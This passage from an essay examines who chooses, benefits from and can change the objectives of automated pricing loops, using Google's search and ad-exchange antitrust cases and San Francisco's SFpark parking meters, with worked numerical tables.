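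A tuning loop falls somewhere between the dog and the cane. Suppose the company that runs an auction goes bankrupt and nobody switches off the server. The software keeps testing reserve prices, adopts whichever earns more, and pays the money into an account that nobody owns. We still have to mention revenue to explain why the reserve rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The loop passes the same tests of goal-directedness as before, even without an owner.

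But the software tunes for revenue only because an employee programmed it to, and a fall in revenue does the software no harm. If Bedau is right that a goal has to be good for somebody, the abandoned loop has lost its goal, although its behaviour hasn't changed. I think the difference is one of control. A trainer can't remove the dog's hunger, but anyone with access to the software can take a minute to change its target from revenue to the number of sales.

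### Four questions about Google's search auction

The table puts the four questions to the people around Google's search advertising auction.

| | Chose the objective? | Benefits from it? | Can replace it? | Answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and senior managers | Managers set the growth target | Yes, through profits | Managers can, at any time | The company does, in court |
| Engineers and other ads staff | They chose how to meet it | Indirectly | They can argue or resign | Not sued, but the judgment binds them |
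| Advertisers | No | Only if better ads come with it | No, but they can spend less | No |
| The public | No | Only if better ads come with it | No, but courts can restrict how Google pursues it | No |

The engineers had more influence than their row shows. They decided how much of a measured gain to count, which changed what a target of 20 per cent growth meant, though no engineer could drop the target.

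Advertisers, by contrast, cut back when prices rose, which strongly affected how much the company achieved, but they had no say in its goal.

Google is the defendant in the search case, but the *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also applies to its officers, directors, agents and employees, and to its successors. An engineer who knew about the order and helped the company break it could face contempt proceedings. If Google sold the business, the buyer would take on the same duties.

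Judge Mehta held Google liable for the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. He treated its price increases as evidence of monopoly power, but did not hold that tuning an auction to raise prices is illegal in itself. Under the law he applied, a company without a monopoly could run the same experiments without having to explain them to advertisers.

### Do platforms have to serve their participants?

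In *Design Choices*, Salomé Viljoen, Jake Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan (2021) criticise how platforms use mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works out rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Vickrey's and Myerson's auctions are classic examples. They argue that the justifications for the method lose their force when a platform company picks the outcome, because the company knows far more about the participants than they know about it and can arrange the rules so that costs fall on them.

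Vickrey wanted honest bids to find the person who valued an item most, and bidding honestly helped the bidder in his auction. Yahoo used its advertisers' bids to calculate new minimum prices, most of which were higher than before, so an honest bid could cost an advertiser money.

The usual reply is that a platform has to serve its participants or it will lose them. Economists model this as a participation constraint, meaning that nobody joins a scheme that leaves them worse off than staying out. Google's decision to show fewer ads on phones, after finding that people learn to ignore them, gives this reply some support.

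But the constraint guarantees participants only as much as they could get elsewhere. Suppose search ads bring a florist $100 a week before she pays for them, and she could make $10 a week by handing out leaflets instead. The operator can charge her almost $90. If a rival site would leave her with $60, the operator can charge her only about $40. The operator's objective is the same in both cases, but the florist keeps six times as much in the second because she has a better alternative.

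Google's advertisers had few alternatives. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, until 2014 they could choose to have their ads appear only when a search matched their keyword exactly or nearly so. Google then removed that option, which brought more advertisers into each auction and raised prices. The court treated this as a case of a company disregarding its customers' wishes without suffering for it in the market.

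The critics' case is therefore strongest, and the reply weakest, where participants can't leave. Even with good alternatives, advertisers can only accept or refuse the company's rules, not write them.

### What the search judgment makes visible

The government and the states asked Mehta to bring back exact matching. He refused because more than ten years had passed and the plaintiffs had no witness from the advertising industry to say that anyone still needed it. Their marketing expert testified only that it would still be useful, and a Google vice president answered that automatic bidding had largely replaced it. So a change that Google made on its own in 2014 stayed in place despite a finding that it had harmed advertisers, mainly because the case took so long.

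He did order Google to disclose changes to its auction. His reason was that hiding its price increases had helped the company earn monopoly profits. The final judgment of December 5, 2025 turns this into a procedure:

1. The court appoints a Technical Committee, a panel of experts who help to enforce the judgment.
2. The plaintiffs, informed by the committee's views, propose which kinds of change Google must report and how often.
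3. Google reports each such change to the committee and the plaintiffs, with either the public notice it gave or a statement of why none is needed.
4. The plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure that they find inadequate.

Google does not have to report experiments, which usually affect only some of its search advertising, but it must disclose any change to the auction that results from one. The exemption is sensible because most experiments never lead to a change, and people who know about a running test can easily disturb it. But it would also have covered Gamma Yellow, so the advertisers in that test would still have paid sharply higher prices without being told.

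Much depends on which changes Google has to disclose. Google warned that reporting everything could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Mehta suggested concentrating on launches, or on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage. If the plaintiffs relied only on such a threshold, Google could keep raising prices in small steps, each just below it. The threshold would probably also have missed the Sapporo pricing change, which relied on steep increases for a small share of spending. Adding up the changes over a year, and counting the advertisers who face the steepest increases, would catch both kinds of increase.

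The auction provision does not change Google's objective. The company can still aim for 20 per cent growth and raise prices to reach it, as long as it reports the changes. Mehta wrote that courts should approach remedies with humility, and that his court had no expertise in buying and selling search ads. A judge who takes that view will be reluctant to tell a company what goal its auction should serve.

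Both sides appealed in early 2026, Google first and then the Justice Department with most of the states, so the judgment may not be final.

### New rules for the ad exchange, same owner

In the separate advertising technology case, Google's tuned settings were part of the offence. According to PPC Land (2026), Judge Leonie Brinkema's 2025 ruling condemned five practices, including Last Look, which gave Google's exchange AdX an advance view of rival bids, and the varying cut that AdX took.

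On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused the plaintiffs' three requests for structural changes. They had asked her to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that makes the final choice in its ad server, the software websites use to choose between offers, and sell the rest of the ad server if competition had not returned after three years. She accepted most of the conduct rules that the two sides had proposed, with changes of her own.

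Her written opinion, made public two weeks later, calls a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the objections she had raised were largely practical. There was no obvious buyer, appeals would delay a sale for years while conduct rules could start to apply within a year, and small websites that use the ad server for free might suffer. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account, she also accepted Google's legal argument that courts do not order sales for the unlawful tying of two products.

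The conduct rules require Google to send AdX's bids in real time to rival ad servers and to Prebid, the open-source software that many websites use to collect bids from several exchanges. Google must also give websites data on winning and losing bids, and publish technical documentation of how its ad server picks the winner, according to Rijo (2026), in *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*. The rules bar Google from bringing back Last Look and from letting its main bidding tool for advertisers favour its own exchange. They last six years, and a court-appointed monitor will oversee them.

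A new rule can change who benefits even though the company's aim stays the same. In the earlier example, an advertiser on AdX bid $10 in each of two auctions, and the best rival offers were $8.20 and $5. AdX varied its cut because it could see those offers. Suppose it can no longer see them and must choose a single cut for both auctions, in whole percentages between 15 and 25.

| AdX's cut | Auctions AdX wins | AdX keeps | Website gets |
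|---|---|---|---|
| Varied after seeing the rival offers | Both | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| 15% in both | Both | $3.00 | $17.00 |
| 17% in both | Both | $3.40 | $16.60 |
| 20% in both | Second only | $2.00 | $16.20 |
| 25% in both | Second only | $2.50 | $15.70 |

An operator tuning for its own revenue would now choose 17 per cent. The website earns 60 cents more than under the varied cut, although nobody at AdX is trying to help it. The rival exchange still sells nothing, but this time because its offers are lower.

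An owner left in place with the same aim may look for moves the rules don't cover. In its brief after the remedies trial, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that conduct rules require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives". Google's history supports this concern. It first gave AdX the right to buy ad space before other exchanges could bid. When websites used header bidding to get around that, Google turned to Last Look. After giving up Last Look, it limited websites' control over minimum prices.

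Google would still have some room to maneuver. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, points out that a connection can exist but be too slow for bids to arrive in time to count, which is why the opinion requires the new connections to be functionally equivalent to Google's internal ones. Rijo also notes that the proposed judgment leaves out DV360, Google's buying software for large advertisers, which Google used for Poirot, its project to lower bids on rival exchanges.

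Google's explanations to search advertisers grew vaguer as its pricing grew more complicated. Publishing the code instead of a description of it would have disclosed settings that a description can leave out. The monitor will have to notice any such omissions.

A sale would not have removed the profit motive either. An independent AdX would still seek revenue and tune its cut, but it would have no ad server of its own to favour and no reason to protect Google's other products. A new owner would therefore mainly change which other interests the objective serves. Google's lawyers answered the argument from distrust by writing that distrust "is not a lever to bypass well-settled antitrust principles", as quoted in AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*. In Montoya's account, Brinkema did not think a court should order a sale simply to be certain that a company has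 no incentive to break the law again.

The European Commission took the other view of much the same conduct. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion and concluded that conduct rules would not be enough, because the company had repeatedly changed its practices without changing their effects. The Commission has not yet decided whether to require a sale.

The American rules are not final either. On October 2 the two sides filed a draft judgment with their competing versions in square brackets. The plaintiffs want AdX open to rivals in six months and Google wants twelve, and they also disagree about the monitor's powers. Brinkema had not signed it by October 6. The Justice Department has left itself room to appeal the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, and Google has said since 2025 that it will appeal the finding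 that it broke the law.

Rival exchanges and publishers are also suing Google for damages. In October 2025, a federal court in New York ruled that private plaintiffs there don't have to prove Google's conduct again, only that it harmed them and by how much. These suits could affect tuning more than a disclosure rule would, because a company has less reason to choose a setting if it expects to pay back what it gains from it.

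Readers and shoppers have no such claim in these cases, although they may bear some of the harm. Macpherson (2026) argues in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google's control of advertising has weakened the news and raised the price of goods. Those effects are plausible but much harder to measure than an exchange's lost sales.

### A city that tunes its parking meters

A public body can run the same kind of loop with a different aim. From 2011 to 2013, San Francisco's transport agency tested SFpark, a scheme in which sensors measured how full each block's metered spaces were. Every couple of months, the agency changed each block's hourly price according to a published rule.

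| Average share of spaces occupied | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | Up 25 cents |
| 60% to 80% | None |
| 30% to 60% | Down 25 cents |
| Below 30% | Down 50 cents |

The agency wanted drivers to find a space without circling the block. It judged each price by occupancy and ignored revenue. According to its own 2014 evaluation, the average price at the meters in the scheme fell by about 4 per cent. The agency later extended the rule to the rest of the city.

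An invented block with ten parking spaces shows how much the aim matters. All ten are full when parking is free, and each extra dollar an hour empties 1.25 of them. The next table compares the city's rule with a loop that changes the price by 25 cents at a time and keeps whichever price earns more.

| Rule | Starting price | Final price | Spaces occupied | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
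| City's occupancy rule | $1.00 | $1.75 | 78% | $13.67 |
| City's occupancy rule | $4.00 | $3.00 | 63% | $18.75 |
| Revenue loop | $1.00 | $4.00 | 50% | $20.00 |
| Revenue loop | $4.00 | $4.00 | 50% | $20.00 |

The revenue loop leaves half the block empty. The city's rule fills more of it but brings in less income. Because the rule allows a range of occupancy, the final price depends on the starting price.

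The four questions have clearer answers here than for Google. The agency chose the objective and can replace it. Drivers benefit if they find spaces more easily, although those on popular blocks pay more. The mayor appoints the agency's directors, so a resident who dislikes the objective can vote against the mayor. A driver from outside the city can't, and is in much the same position as a florist who buys search ads.

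The aim can change even under public ownership. A city short of money could lower the band in which prices stay unchanged from 60–80 per cent to 45–55 per cent. With the same sensors and procedure, the software would then raise the invented block's price from $3 to $3.75, where the block earns within 8 cents an hour of the maximum. Because the city publishes the rule, drivers could see the change.
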